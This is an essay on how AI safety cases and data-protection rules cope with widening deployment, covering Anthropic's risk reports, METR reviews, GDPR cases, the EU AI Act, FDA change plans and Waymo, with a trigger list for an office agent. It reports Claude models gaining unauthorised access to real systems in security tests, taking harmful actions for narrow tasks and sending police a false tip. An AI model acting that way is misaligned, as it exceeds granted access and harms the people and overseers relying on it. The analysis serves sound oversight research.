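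The worst outcome would have been for the April exclusion to become permanent, and that didn't happen. But the claim that replaced it is weaker than the one it accompanies, and it takes up only about a page of a 186-page report. The comparison with internal use also needs care, because external use can be less dangerous than internal use and still become more dangerous than it was before, especially if both are growing.

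The August report also claims separately that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. In the pilot, Anthropic had said that it knew of no consistent dangerous goals beyond the concerns it had already discussed. Acknowledging the models' faults and estimating their harm is more realistic, but it requires Anthropic to predict where people will use the models, since the same fault can be harmless in a test folder and serious on a live system.

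The incidents of that summer, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, illustrate the difficulty. Anthropic attributed them to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It said earlier system cards had described both. One event in the October list was an "unexpected and egregiously misaligned action" by a model that had already passed an alignment audit. If Anthropic had already documented the tendency behind such an action, it could argue that the action wasn't unexpected. A known fault would then not trigger a new assessment, even if its consequences were new.

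Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The change is consistent with April, when the risk was already higher than before but Anthropic kept the old label. Its rating for automated research also rose, from "very low" in February to "low" in August. ai.rud.is noted that Anthropic was less confident in this rating, because the models had become too capable for its best tests in that area as well.

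METR published two reviews, which differ in strength as evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Still, a review on those terms can't establish much about how people use Claude.

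Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. The section METR reviewed bears on the October claim that people take part in all critical safety research, even though it isn't about sabotage. The more research the models can do alone, the more that claim depends on Anthropic choosing to keep people involved.

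### Did the argument erode, or did Anthropic maintain it?

A safety case is supposed to change during a system's life, so a new version isn't evidence of failure. Anthropic published its main assumptions, lowered ratings when the evidence got weaker and eventually raised its assessment of the overall risk. It gave METR unredacted material for the early reviews and revised its reports in response. The head of finance did none of this for the office agent. Zvi, who was sceptical of the reports at first, came to value them because Anthropic disclosed alarming things it didn't have to.

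The less favourable reading is that support for the argument weakened step by step while the conclusion stayed the same. From October to April, Anthropic kept the words "very low" while its confidence in limited use declined, one claim about context disappeared and three of the nine pathways dropped out. Each version is reasonable by itself, and a reader who compared it only with the previous one would see modest changes. A reviewer can approve a long series of small expansions in the same way.

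It is hard to say how much of the higher risk came from wider use, because the model also changed each time. Opus 4, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and the models in the August report differ in ability, training and behaviour. A clean test would keep the model fixed and widen only its use, but Anthropic writes a new report mainly when it has a new model. Wider use and greater ability also arrive together because, as Anthropic said in the pilot, people give more work to a model that does it well.

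On balance, Anthropic maintained the argument well when the model changed and less well when the context did. A new model led to new tests, a new report and usually a new review. When use widened, the next report mostly just described what people were already doing or were about to do. In February the company described agents working without operators and expected other developers to use Claude, but it didn't say whether either change had triggered the investigation that its own list called for.

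Anthropic can also maintain only the parts of the context it knows about. It overlooked the contractors using Claude without biological filters, and it took more than two months to find the false tip a model had sent to the police. Both happened in its own work, where it had far better access to the records than it has inside a government or another company.

Anthropic could have kept the claim about other developers in the February list, with a note that it no longer expected the claim to hold. Readers would then have known which part of the October argument to stop relying on, and Anthropic would have had to explain there what had replaced it.

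## Does the GDPR's purpose limitation stop function creep?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to state why it wants personal data before collecting it, and to judge any new purpose against the original one. This rule, called purpose limitation, is probably the closest thing in law to a general ban on function creep. No such rule obliged Anthropic to compare the new version of its safety argument with the first when it dropped a claim about context.

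### The rule and the ways around it

Article 5(1)(b), quoted in PANELFIT's EU-funded guidelines, allows organisations to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars them from processing it further in a way that is "incompatible with those purposes".

A new purpose can differ from the old one without being "incompatible" with it. A shop that collected addresses to deliver heaters can presumably use them to warn customers of a fire risk. For less obvious cases, Article 6(4) lists five factors to consider: the link between the purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the possible consequences and the safeguards. The article sets no weights or threshold for these factors, and the organisation that wants the new use applies the test itself.

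Bird & Bird's *Lawfulness of processing and further processing* describes two exceptions to the test. The people concerned can consent to the new purpose, or a law can authorise it to protect something like national security or a criminal investigation. Consent doesn't help an employer much, because employees may not feel free to refuse.

The GDPR also treats research, statistics and archiving in the public interest as compatible purposes, given suitable safeguards, even if the organisation collected the data for something else. PANELFIT's *Purpose compatibility* notes that lawyers still dispute whether the five-factor test applies to them anyway.

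A smaller allowance in Recital 50, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, treats reporting a possible crime to the authorities as a legitimate interest, unless a duty of secrecy forbids it. If the office agent found signs of bribery in an invoice, the company could tell the police. The recital covers individual cases, or several cases relating to the same crime, so it doesn't obviously support searching everyone's email for crimes in general.

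### Reading the staff's email

The office agent's second expansion gave it access to employees' email, which the company held so that people could correspond. Before anyone can apply the test, the company has to name a specific new purpose, such as "answering suppliers' questions about invoices". "Making the agent more useful" is too vague because it could cover anything in the inbox.

| Factor | What the company would have to consider | Likely result |
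|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Suppliers send invoice queries by email, but most staff email has nothing to do with invoices | Favourable for the finance inbox, unfavourable elsewhere |
| Context and relationship | Employees depend on the company for their jobs, and outsiders wrote to a particular person | Unfavourable |
| Nature of the data | Inboxes contain sick notes, union business and complaints about managers | Unfavourable |
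| Possible consequences | Suppliers get faster answers, but the agent might reveal a private message | Mixed |
| Safeguards | The company could limit the agent to invoice messages and log its searches | Depends on what the company does |

Reading the finance department's correspondence with suppliers would probably pass the test. The company instead opened the inboxes of all 400 employees, which would probably fail. The test works quite well here because it leads to a narrower change that would still serve most of the company's purpose.

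The company might reply that the agent serves no new purpose, because the company kept email for correspondence and the agent helps with correspondence. It might add that a human assistant can read a manager's messages on the same basis. A regulator who accepted this argument would have no need to apply the five factors. The argument is fairly good for a shared finance mailbox but poor for a message to a colleague about an illness, and an administrator in a hurry may not distinguish between the two.

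### Digi

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) applied the rule to a much more ordinary system in 2022. When Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, had a technical problem in April 2018, it copied about a third of its customer data into a separate database to run tests, according to the legal publisher Lexxion. It left the copy in place afterwards. In September 2019 an ethical hacker got into the test database and told Digi.

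Digi reported the breach to the Hungarian data protection authority, which fined it 100 million forints (a little under €300,000 at the time). According to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the authority found that Digi had kept identifiable data for almost a year and a half without a purpose, and that its failure to delete the copy had directly allowed the breach. Digi appealed, and a Budapest court asked the CJEU to interpret the law.

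In *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság*, the CJEU treated copying customer data for testing and keeping the copy as separate questions. Testing was a new purpose, but it could be compatible with the original one, which was to supply Digi's subscribers. Errors in a customer database can interrupt the service subscribers pay for, and customers could reasonably expect their provider to fix such errors. The CJEU left the final decision on compatibility to the Hungarian court.

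Keeping the copy came under a different rule, storage limitation, which forbids holding identifiable data for longer than the purpose requires. Once Digi had finished its tests and corrected the errors, it no longer needed the test database and could not lawfully keep it, even though it could still hold the same data in its main customer database.

A compatibility test therefore isn't enough on its own, because an organisation applies it when a new use begins. Digi might have passed in April 2018 with an honest description of what it was doing. The hacker is the only person known to have later found a new use for the data. Digi kept the data after the purpose had ended, which didn't require anyone to decide to use it for something else.

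AI agents can easily produce this kind of leftover data. The office agent might copy an email into its memory to answer one supplier, which could well be compatible with the original purpose, and then keep the copy for months. An expiry date on the copy would help more than a better description of the purpose.

### Meta's training data

A harder case is training an AI model on data that people posted for other reasons. In 2025 Meta announced that it would train its models on public data from adult users in Europe. A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training, arguing in part that Meta had not shown a legitimate interest, according to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*.

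The court refused on 23 May 2025. heise online's *Urgent decision* reports that the court held Meta was pursuing a legitimate purpose and needed no consent. Training required large amounts of data that Meta couldn't reliably anonymise, and the court saw no less intrusive method that would be equally effective. Meta had informed users the year before, and they could object. Digital Policy Alert adds that the court considered Meta's measures to reduce the impact on users.

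This reasoning mostly concerns whether Meta had a legal basis for training. Whether training is compatible with the original purpose is a separate question. Under the law before the GDPR, European regulators held that a new legal basis couldn't by itself make processing for an incompatible purpose lawful. But what people could reasonably expect matters to both questions, and Meta's case is weakest there, because someone who posted holiday photos in 2012 did it to show them to other people.

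The Hamburg data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, made this objection at the hearing. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), he argued that users could not have foreseen AI training when they posted the older material. He also disputed that posts were public if readers had to log in to see them. But he considered it legally possible to use what people had published since mid-2024, when they could have known of Meta's plans.

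That distinction is sensible, but it also means that a company can change what people are supposed to expect by telling them, and many won't notice. Taylor Wessing (2025) therefore warns in its analysis of the court's published reasons that a general reference in a privacy policy may not be enough. The court suggested that users would be more likely to expect training that improves the product they are using, but Meta was planning a separate model that it would market independently of Facebook and Instagram.

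Another problem was sensitive data, such as posts about health. The court thought that people who post about their own health on a public account must know that anyone can read it. For posts about somebody else's health, the judges thought the ban on using sensitive data would apply only after that person asked for its removal, though heise online's *Cologne ruling* notes that they weren't entirely sure. This interpretation puts a heavy burden on people who may not know that the post exists.

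The ruling was one court's preliminary assessment, made in urgent proceedings, that the training was lawful. It does not settle the question of purpose limitation. Although the ruling is final for those proceedings, either side can still bring a full case.

### Purposes nobody can list in advance

An employer can say why it keeps an email archive, but it will find it harder to say in advance why a general-purpose agent will read that archive, because the reason depends on what people later ask the agent to do.

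In a January 2026 report on agents, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, listed among the new risks that organisations may set purposes too broadly in order to allow for open-ended tasks. It also warned about agents with no clear purpose and agents connected to databases they don't need. In its view, the choice of data and tools affects how the law applies to an agent. A dispute over purpose would therefore involve the system's permissions as well as the wording of a privacy notice.

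Drawing on the ICO's report, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) advises companies to set a specific purpose for each processing activity and not to use an agent's open-endedness to justify a broad one. The office agent would then have one purpose for answering invoice queries and another for making payments. It would have none for searching staff email until someone could explain why that was necessary. However, the report is an early statement of the ICO's thinking, and Inside Privacy points out that the ICO said it did not intend the report as guidance.

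The French regulator, the CNIL, took a more flexible approach to training in February 2025. A developer that can't define every future application of a general-purpose system may instead describe the type of system and illustrate its main potential functions. This is realistic for a developer, which doesn't know what its customers will build, but it would be much too lenient for a company installing an agent in its own finance department. The Spanish regulator, the AEPD, published guidance specifically on agents in February 2026. It pays particular attention to agents' memory, which can carry data from one task into another.

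Even when the purpose is specific, an agent can find and disclose sensitive data while carrying out a task. Suppose a clerk asks it why an invoice is late. It searches the email, finds that the colleague responsible is in hospital, and tells the supplier. The purpose was specific and the clerk's request was normal, but the company has disclosed health data. The ICO lists unintended use of sensitive data and processing beyond what a task needs among the risks of agents. To prevent such disclosures, the company would have to restrict what the agent can open or send. A well-worded purpose helps the company decide what to restrict but doesn't enforce the restriction.

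### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. One amendment would confirm that reusing personal data for scientific research is automatically compatible with the original purpose, as Mondaq explains. This would make clear that organisations do not also need to apply the five-factor test for such reuse.

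Much then depends on what counts as research. The EU's data protection bodies supported a single definition but wanted a more precise one, according to Stevens & Bolton, a law firm. The member states, in the Council of the EU, responded with a definition based on principles such as independence and verifiable results, but still treated research as automatically compatible with the data's original purpose. The Council's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would let companies conduct such research and apply the results commercially. An AI developer might therefore try to describe some of its training as research. It would have to show that the work was independent and contributed to general knowledge, which is plausible for a published study but much less so for a secret product.

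Under the same draft, developing or using AI can be a legitimate interest "where appropriate". Companies would still have to balance that interest against people's rights and follow the GDPR's other principles, including purpose limitation. The draft would also allow sensitive data that gets into a training set by accident, if the developer has tried to keep it out. Once an AI system is in use, this exception would not cover sensitive data that people give it or that it acquires directly, such as the message about the colleague in hospital.

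The member states agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that they kept the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. Purpose limitation applies only to personal data, so a narrower definition would have reduced what it covers. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the agreed text allows companies to train AI on personal data where they have a legitimate interest, and that people would keep a right to object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

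Before the October agreement, the Irish presidency of the Council made a proposal that was leaked. *KI*, by the privacy group noyb, calls it "digital expropriation" and says it would put AI companies' pursuit of profit above Europeans' fundamental rights. That would be unfair to the June draft, which includes a balancing test. But the Cologne ruling shows that such a test can favour a company even when many people didn't expect the new use.

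None of this is law yet, so the existing test still applies. Parliament has to adopt a position before the final negotiations can begin, and Rudl reported in October that it was due to do so in February. On 7 December, *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament's negotiations had paused because of divisions within the EPP, its largest group.

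### A model for AI safety?

Article 6(4) of the GDPR makes an organisation compare a new purpose with the one for which it initially collected the data. Most reviews of AI agents lack such a requirement. Under a similar rule, the twelfth reviewer in the earlier example of 12 small changes would have had to go back to the head of finance's email.

The baseline can still move because it is attached to each piece of data when the company collects it. If the company rewrites its privacy notice, the new purpose covers messages that arrive afterwards. Fuchs's distinction between posts from before and after mid-2024 works this way. After a few years, most of the data in use is new, and the original purpose protects only the older data. A safety argument would need a baseline that is attached to the system and stays fixed until somebody deliberately makes a new argument.

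Purposes are also a poor description of what an agent can do. Giving all 400 employees access to the office agent doesn't change why the company processes invoices, and letting suppliers question the agent through a web form doesn't obviously change that either. The company always collected invoices to pay them, so sending replies and making small payments without approval fit the original purpose. Only the email access clearly calls for the compatibility test. Someone relying on purpose limitation alone could therefore miss four of the five steps, though the GDPR's rules on security and on using no more data than necessary would catch some of them.

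An organisation can also choose a purpose so broad that any use fits it. The law requires purposes to be specific, but that requirement has no effect until a regulator notices a breach. Digi's copy existed for about 17 months before anyone outside complained, and the CJEU ruled four and a half years after Digi made it. In the Meta case, the court ruled before the training was due to start, but only provisionally. If a later court disagrees, the model will already contain information from the data. According to the Council's June draft, removing memorised data can require re-engineering a model.

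People can sometimes discover a new use of their data by asking an organisation what it holds on them. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) notes that Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights at work. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would let organisations refuse requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. Turki reports on a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the proposal weakens the rights of all workers in the EU. A union institute has an obvious interest in the question, but its concern is reasonable. An employee who suspects that an agent is reading staff email may have no other way to check, and is quite likely to be in a dispute with the employer.

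Legislators can also add purposes, as the EU did for Eurodac and Singapore did for TraceTogether under its own law. The UK has made this even easier. Its version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) now has a separate article on further processing, Article 8A, which refers to a list of purposes that automatically count as compatible with the original purpose, such as detecting crime and safeguarding vulnerable people. Ministers can add to that list by regulation. Each addition may be justified, but a safety argument that relies on the law forbidding a use then needs someone to keep checking the law.

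Purpose limitation was never meant to deal with harms that involve no personal data, and much of what can go wrong with an agent is of this kind. If the office agent emails one supplier's prices to another, the victim is a company, and company prices are generally not personal data. Paying a fraudster or deleting a product catalogue can be ruinous without affecting anyone's privacy.

A safety rule could usefully borrow the duty to write down the intended use first and compare later uses with it. The description would have to include the users, permissions and human checks as well as the purpose, and someone other than the person requesting the change should do the comparison.

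### Purpose limitation for models

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the law scholar Hannah Ruschemeier propose extending purpose limitation from data to trained models. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025), they argue that the GDPR no longer applies once an organisation has anonymised its training data or turned it into a model that doesn't identify anyone. Others can then reuse the model for purposes that the people who supplied the data never agreed to. For example, a model trained on data that patients contributed to medical research could later help an insurer set prices or an employer screen applicants.

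Their proposal would require whoever trains a model to define its purpose in advance, and would restrict the model's use to that purpose. This addresses a gap, because the insurer may never see a patient's record, and asking whether it misused the patients' data overlooks the harm to the people it charges more. Those people may not even have been in the training data.

One reply is that the proposal suits specialised models much better than general-purpose ones. A model that predicts psychiatric illness has a purpose its developers can state in a sentence, and screening job applicants clearly falls outside it. But the model inside the office agent was built to help with almost any text. Restricting it to that purpose would exclude very little, and restricting it to a narrower one would forbid thousands of harmless uses that nobody had thought of.

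The developer could instead list forbidden uses, such as scoring people for insurance. But the office agent's model did nothing outside its general purpose at any of the five steps. The company changed who had access to it and what it could do, so the restriction would have to apply to the deployment, as the EU AI Act's "intended purpose" partly does.

Enforcement would also be difficult for models whose weights anyone can download, because a developer can't recall the copies. But a ban on using a medical model to screen applicants could still deter large insurers and employers, which are easy to find and have a lot to lose.

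## Can a change of context be made to trigger a new safety assessment?

The EU AI Act bases duties on a system's "intended purpose", and changing that purpose can require a company to reassess the system. The United States has a related rule for medical software, and California has one for driverless cars. A company running an AI agent could draw on all three rules when choosing its re-evaluation triggers, which are events named in advance that require someone to reassess the safety argument.

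### The EU AI Act

The Act reserves its strictest duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider (usually the developer) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements for a stated purpose.

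Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that this is a change that wasn't foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its assessed purpose. The duty applies even if the modified system stays with the organisation already using it (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 43*).

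Customers can trigger the rule too. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Schnurr imagines a retailer whose software passed an assessment for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer probably makes a substantial modification if it starts using the software to judge employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates.

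Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might start using the same software for every job it advertises, or use the vendor's settings page to lower the shortlist cut-off. Neither change alters the code, but both could affect who gets a job. Schnurr wants regulators to publish examples of changes that do and don't count, and lists kinds of change to consider, including new tools, weaker filters and changes to human oversight. A regulator who adopted the list would cover much of an agent's deployment context.

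When a customer takes over as provider, the original provider must supply technical documentation, describe known failure modes and give targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor could therefore include such a statement in its terms and leave the customer to do the assessment with little help.

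### Why general-purpose agents fit badly

A substantial modification is a departure from an assessed baseline, and a general-purpose assistant usually has no such baseline. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company gives all its employees the same assistant. Human resources staff use it to summarise CVs, and some later ask it to compare the candidates systematically. At some point the assistant is helping to select staff, though nobody has modified it, and it is unclear whether the company has become the provider of a high-risk system.

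Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many companies that merely use an assistant into providers. The concern is reasonable, though the think tank that published the paper, CERRE, received support for the series from members including Apple and Microsoft. But with a high threshold, a company could screen applicants with a general assistant and avoid the duties that apply to a purpose-built screening tool.

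An agent that plans its own work may contribute to a high-risk purpose that nobody deployed it for. Article 25 is written for cases where a person decides to repurpose a system, so it is hard to say who made the change when an agent does this.

A change to one system can also affect another. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's vendor improves it under a plan covered by the original assessment. The second system now receives scores on a different scale and may miss patients who are getting worse, yet neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. The finance director's cash forecast depends on the office agent in a similar way.

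The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a company that modifies such a model can become the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than one third of the relevant computing power. Only computing power used for training counts towards this threshold, so connecting an unchanged model to staff email doesn't count.

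None of the office agent's five expansions would clearly trigger a new conformity assessment, because answering invoice queries and paying suppliers aren't on the high-risk list. The company would come much closer to triggering one if a manager asked the agent to rank job applicants. This distinction makes sense for a law that concentrates on uses affecting people's lives and rights, but it leaves the company to judge most changes in an office agent's permissions.

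Even the high-risk rules don't apply yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. They were delayed partly because European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards companies need. As of December 2026, a company that turns an assistant into a CV-sorting tool doesn't need a new conformity assessment under these rules.

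Other parts of the Act already apply. The first bans took effect in February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025 and most of the remaining rules in August 2026. The August 2026 rules include a duty to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, which would probably cover the office agent's web form for suppliers. But a notice on the form wouldn't help anyone judge whether the agent should still have access to staff email.

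### Changes agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application when a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI software, which manufacturers may want to retrain often. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If a later change follows the plan, the manufacturer doesn't have to apply again.

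FDA guidance from 2024 recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, set out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The FDA agrees in advance which changes are allowed and what results they must achieve, but the manufacturer still has to run the tests when it makes a change.

One example is Caption Guidance, software that shows nurses and other users how to move an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before Congress passed the new law, and later highlighted the manufacturer's use of such a plan for future changes.

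A device's plan may not cover a change of users. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA imagined an app that helps dermatologists assess skin lesions from phone photographs. The manufacturer could extend it to similar cameras under the plan, but offering it directly to patients would need a new review, because patients would face risks the plan didn't cover. Letting suppliers question the office agent is the same kind of change.

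The law also prevents a series of planned changes to one device from becoming the baseline for the next. Many devices reach the American market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device has changed under a plan, the comparison must use the version the FDA originally cleared.

A similar plan would suit routine changes to the office agent. The head of finance could agree in advance that the company may install a new model version if it does at least as well as the original on last year's invoices and finance staff still check every draft. A plan for access to staff email would be harder to write, since the company would have to know what the agent might find there. Plans can also be too broad. Schnurr notes that providers under the AI Act can choose strategically how many future changes to include in the first assessment.

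### Waymo's expansion

A driverless car's operational design domain is the set of places, roads, speeds and weather conditions in which its driving system is meant to work. In California, a company needs approval before it extends a commercial driverless service beyond the domain in its permit. In August 2023, regulators let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, and in March 2024 they approved service in Los Angeles.

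Waymo also set stages of its own. Its employees rode on freeways without a human driver long before the company offered such trips to the public in November 2025. Each stage gave the company experience while exposing relatively few people to a possible fault.

Waymo publishes much more evidence than most AI developers. Its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. This is strong evidence of safety on the streets where the cars had been driving. The human figures excluded freeways, so the comparison couldn't show how safe the cars would be there.

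In 2025 Waymo opened its service to the public in Austin and Atlanta. That September, one of its cars drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. The federal road safety regulator opened an investigation in October. Austin's school district, which has cameras on its buses, reported 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars during that school year. The district said violations had continued after Waymo's first attempt at a fix. In December Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles by installing an update. No injuries had been reported.

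Limits on places and roads were unlikely to catch this problem, because ordinary streets with school buses were inside the approved domain. Texas and Georgia also didn't require a permit like California's at the time. A car that passes a bus without hitting anybody doesn't appear in crash statistics, so Waymo's published results could remain excellent while its cars repeatedly broke an important rule.

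It isn't clear that the expansion caused the fault. The cars may have passed school buses in older markets where nobody was counting incidents. Gated expansion still limited how many vehicles were affected, and Waymo could update all of them at once. The case suggests that a company should combine limits on expansion with checks by outsiders who can see failures its own measurements miss.

| | EU AI Act | FDA change plans | Driverless cars in California |
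|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a change | An unforeseen change that affects compliance or the intended purpose | A significant change outside the agreed plan | Commercial service outside the approved domain |
| Who must notice it | Whoever makes the change, including a customer | The manufacturer | The company running the cars |
| What happens next | A new conformity assessment, once the high-risk rules apply | A new application | The company needs approval before it expands |

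All three schemes rely first on the company to recognise the change it wants to make. But each also has a written baseline, so a regulator can later show that the company should have recognised it.

### Boundaries and triggers for safety cases

AI safety cases could include similar rules even where no regulator requires them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that developers include re-evaluation triggers and measurable validity boundaries. A validity boundary is a stated condition that must be true for the argument to hold, such as "only finance staff use the agent". Giving a salesperson an account would cross that boundary and trigger a re-evaluation.

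*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to RobotCorp, an invented company that wants an AI agent to write software for its robots. The paper draws a boundary between the system RobotCorp would assess and the environment it would take as given. The system includes the configured model, its permissions, the monitoring of its code and the protections in the robots. The base model as Google supplied it, the internet and RobotCorp's other departments are part of the environment.

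The record also covers how the system may change while the safety claim is in force. RobotCorp's claim lasts three months. If the company moves to a new model version during that time, the updated agent can't add code to the company's software until somebody revalidates it. This is useful because the agent loses that ability automatically, and a manager who wants it back has a reason to get the assessment done.

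Dynamic safety cases go further by connecting claims to live measurements. Lee and colleagues describe a pattern for claiming that a system remains acceptably safe after an update. The company sets acceptable limits for safety indicators in advance, then tracks the indicators. If one goes outside its limits, the evidence no longer supports the claim. For the office agent, one indicator could be the share of payments made without a person's approval.

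The evidence in their pattern includes a comparison with the previous version, so the baseline can still shift unless the company also compares each version with the one it first assessed.

Somebody also has to check that the triggers work. Dykstra proposes measuring "invalidation latency", the time it takes an organisation to recognise that its earlier understanding no longer applies. An auditor could change a tool permission, alter a prompt or switch off some monitoring, and see whether anyone identifies the affected safety claims. Dykstra also suggests that an agent's authority should shrink when the evidence for it weakens.

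### A trigger list for the office agent

The head of finance could have added a list like this to the original email. The thresholds are only examples, and another company might reasonably choose different ones.

| What the company watches | At the start | Trigger | Immediate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 20 finance staff | More than 30 users, or anyone outside finance | Block the new accounts |
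| Data the agent can read | One invoice folder | Any new source | Keep the source disconnected |
| Ways to send data out | None without a person | Any new one, including web links and images | Keep it switched off |
| Unchecked actions | None | More than 1% of messages or payments in a month | Restore approval for all of them |
| Quality of checking | Staff catch about 95% of planted errors | They catch 16 or fewer out of 20 in a month | Stop payments and messages |
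| Reliance | Only finance staff use the drafts | Another team or system regularly uses the output | Tell that team what the trial covered |
| Model | The version in the trial | Any new version | Keep the old version or pause the agent |
| Time | Date of the email | Six months without a new assessment | Let permissions lapse |

After any of these events, someone other than the person who wants the change would compare the agent with the original email and decide whether the email's reasoning still holds. All five of the company's expansions would have set off at least one trigger. The company might still have approved some of them, perhaps after testing whether people outside finance could catch the agent's mistakes.

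Software can enforce the triggers for users, data and outgoing channels before a change takes effect. Limits on checking and reliance are harder to enforce because both can change without anybody asking for permission. The company has to measure them and accept that it may discover changes late.

Setting the trigger at 16 is a compromise between missed problems and false alarms. If staff catch 95% of errors, they will catch 16 or fewer out of 20 in only about 1.6% of months, which means one false alarm roughly every five years. If their true rate falls to 80%, the trigger goes off in about 59% of months, so the company has an 83% chance of noticing within two months. With a trigger of 17, the company would notice the decline sooner but have a false alarm about once a year.

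### Objections

The most obvious objection is that agents change too often for anyone to reassess them each time. The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months. If every change needed that much work, a company making one change a month would need four full-time reviewers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that dynamic safety cases could produce more evidence than people can handle, and that the standards and automation needed to manage it are missing.

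A reassessment can reuse earlier evidence. Schnurr points to EU product guidance under which a manufacturer needn't repeat tests for aspects that a modification doesn't affect. If five more people join the finance team, the company may need to check their training but has no reason to retest what the agent can read. Evidence can be reused this way only if the safety argument records which evidence supports which assumption. Plans agreed in advance can cover many routine changes.

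People can also game thresholds. A department could run two agents with 30 users each, or split a 900-euro invoice into two payments that each stay below the 500-euro limit. The company can count users and payments across all its agents. It can also make some triggers yes-or-no questions that leave little room for argument, such as whether an agent has gained a new way to send email. Any number will still be partly arbitrary, and even the RobotCorp case used a target of 1 in 10,000 without deriving it. But an arbitrary limit is useful if crossing it makes somebody explain why the agent is still safe.

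Vendors face a different problem, because they often can't see how customers use their models. RobotCorp couldn't rely on DeepMind's safety case partly because it assumed Google's own oversight. As Barrett and colleagues write, "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". The case also addressed far larger harms than the $10 million in losses RobotCorp wanted to avoid.

They recommend that vendors supply written conditions of use with their models, as makers of safety components for cars and railways do. The vendor would state which claims it supports, under which assumptions, and what the customer must do. The vendor would be responsible for announcing changes to the model, and the customer for watching for changes in users, permissions and checks. This division is sensible because each side watches what it can see. However, it depends on vendors giving customers enough information,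 and Barrett and colleagues found that developers of frontier models don't currently provide such component safety cases.

Commercial pressure is harder to guard against. A company that expects to save money by widening access may rush the assessment or raise the threshold for triggering one. Expiring permissions won't prevent this if the company approves every renewal without review. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* therefore argues for governance that gives someone the authority to veto a deployment.

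Regulators can exercise that authority from outside the company. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a competitor of Waymo, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The head of finance doesn't have comparable independence if their own boss is asking for the change.

### What has anyone tried?

Product regulators have used gates and change plans on real systems, but none of the four works on safety cases reports testing its triggers on a deployed AI agent. In the 12-week RobotCorp exercise, team members played the safety expert and the decision-maker. They couldn't justify deploying the agent as the company first proposed, so they narrowed the proposal and changed the decision to whether RobotCorp should invest in more controls and evidence. The result is useful for planning, but it can't show whether a busy company would notice a change six months after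 launch.

Lee and colleagues include a case study of a real government pilot in which a language model replaced one of two people scoring bids for contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, the model and a person disagreed 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two people. The study tested whether the new arrangement was at least as consistent as the old one. It didn't follow the system through an update or a change of users, so it provides no evidence about their method for tracking a system through such changes.

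Dykstra says the mechanisms for detecting an invalid assumption and starting the right review remain "largely unspecified". The nearest example from practice is Anthropic's list of events that would undermine its safety argument for Claude. Anthropic's experience doesn't show that such a list works by itself.

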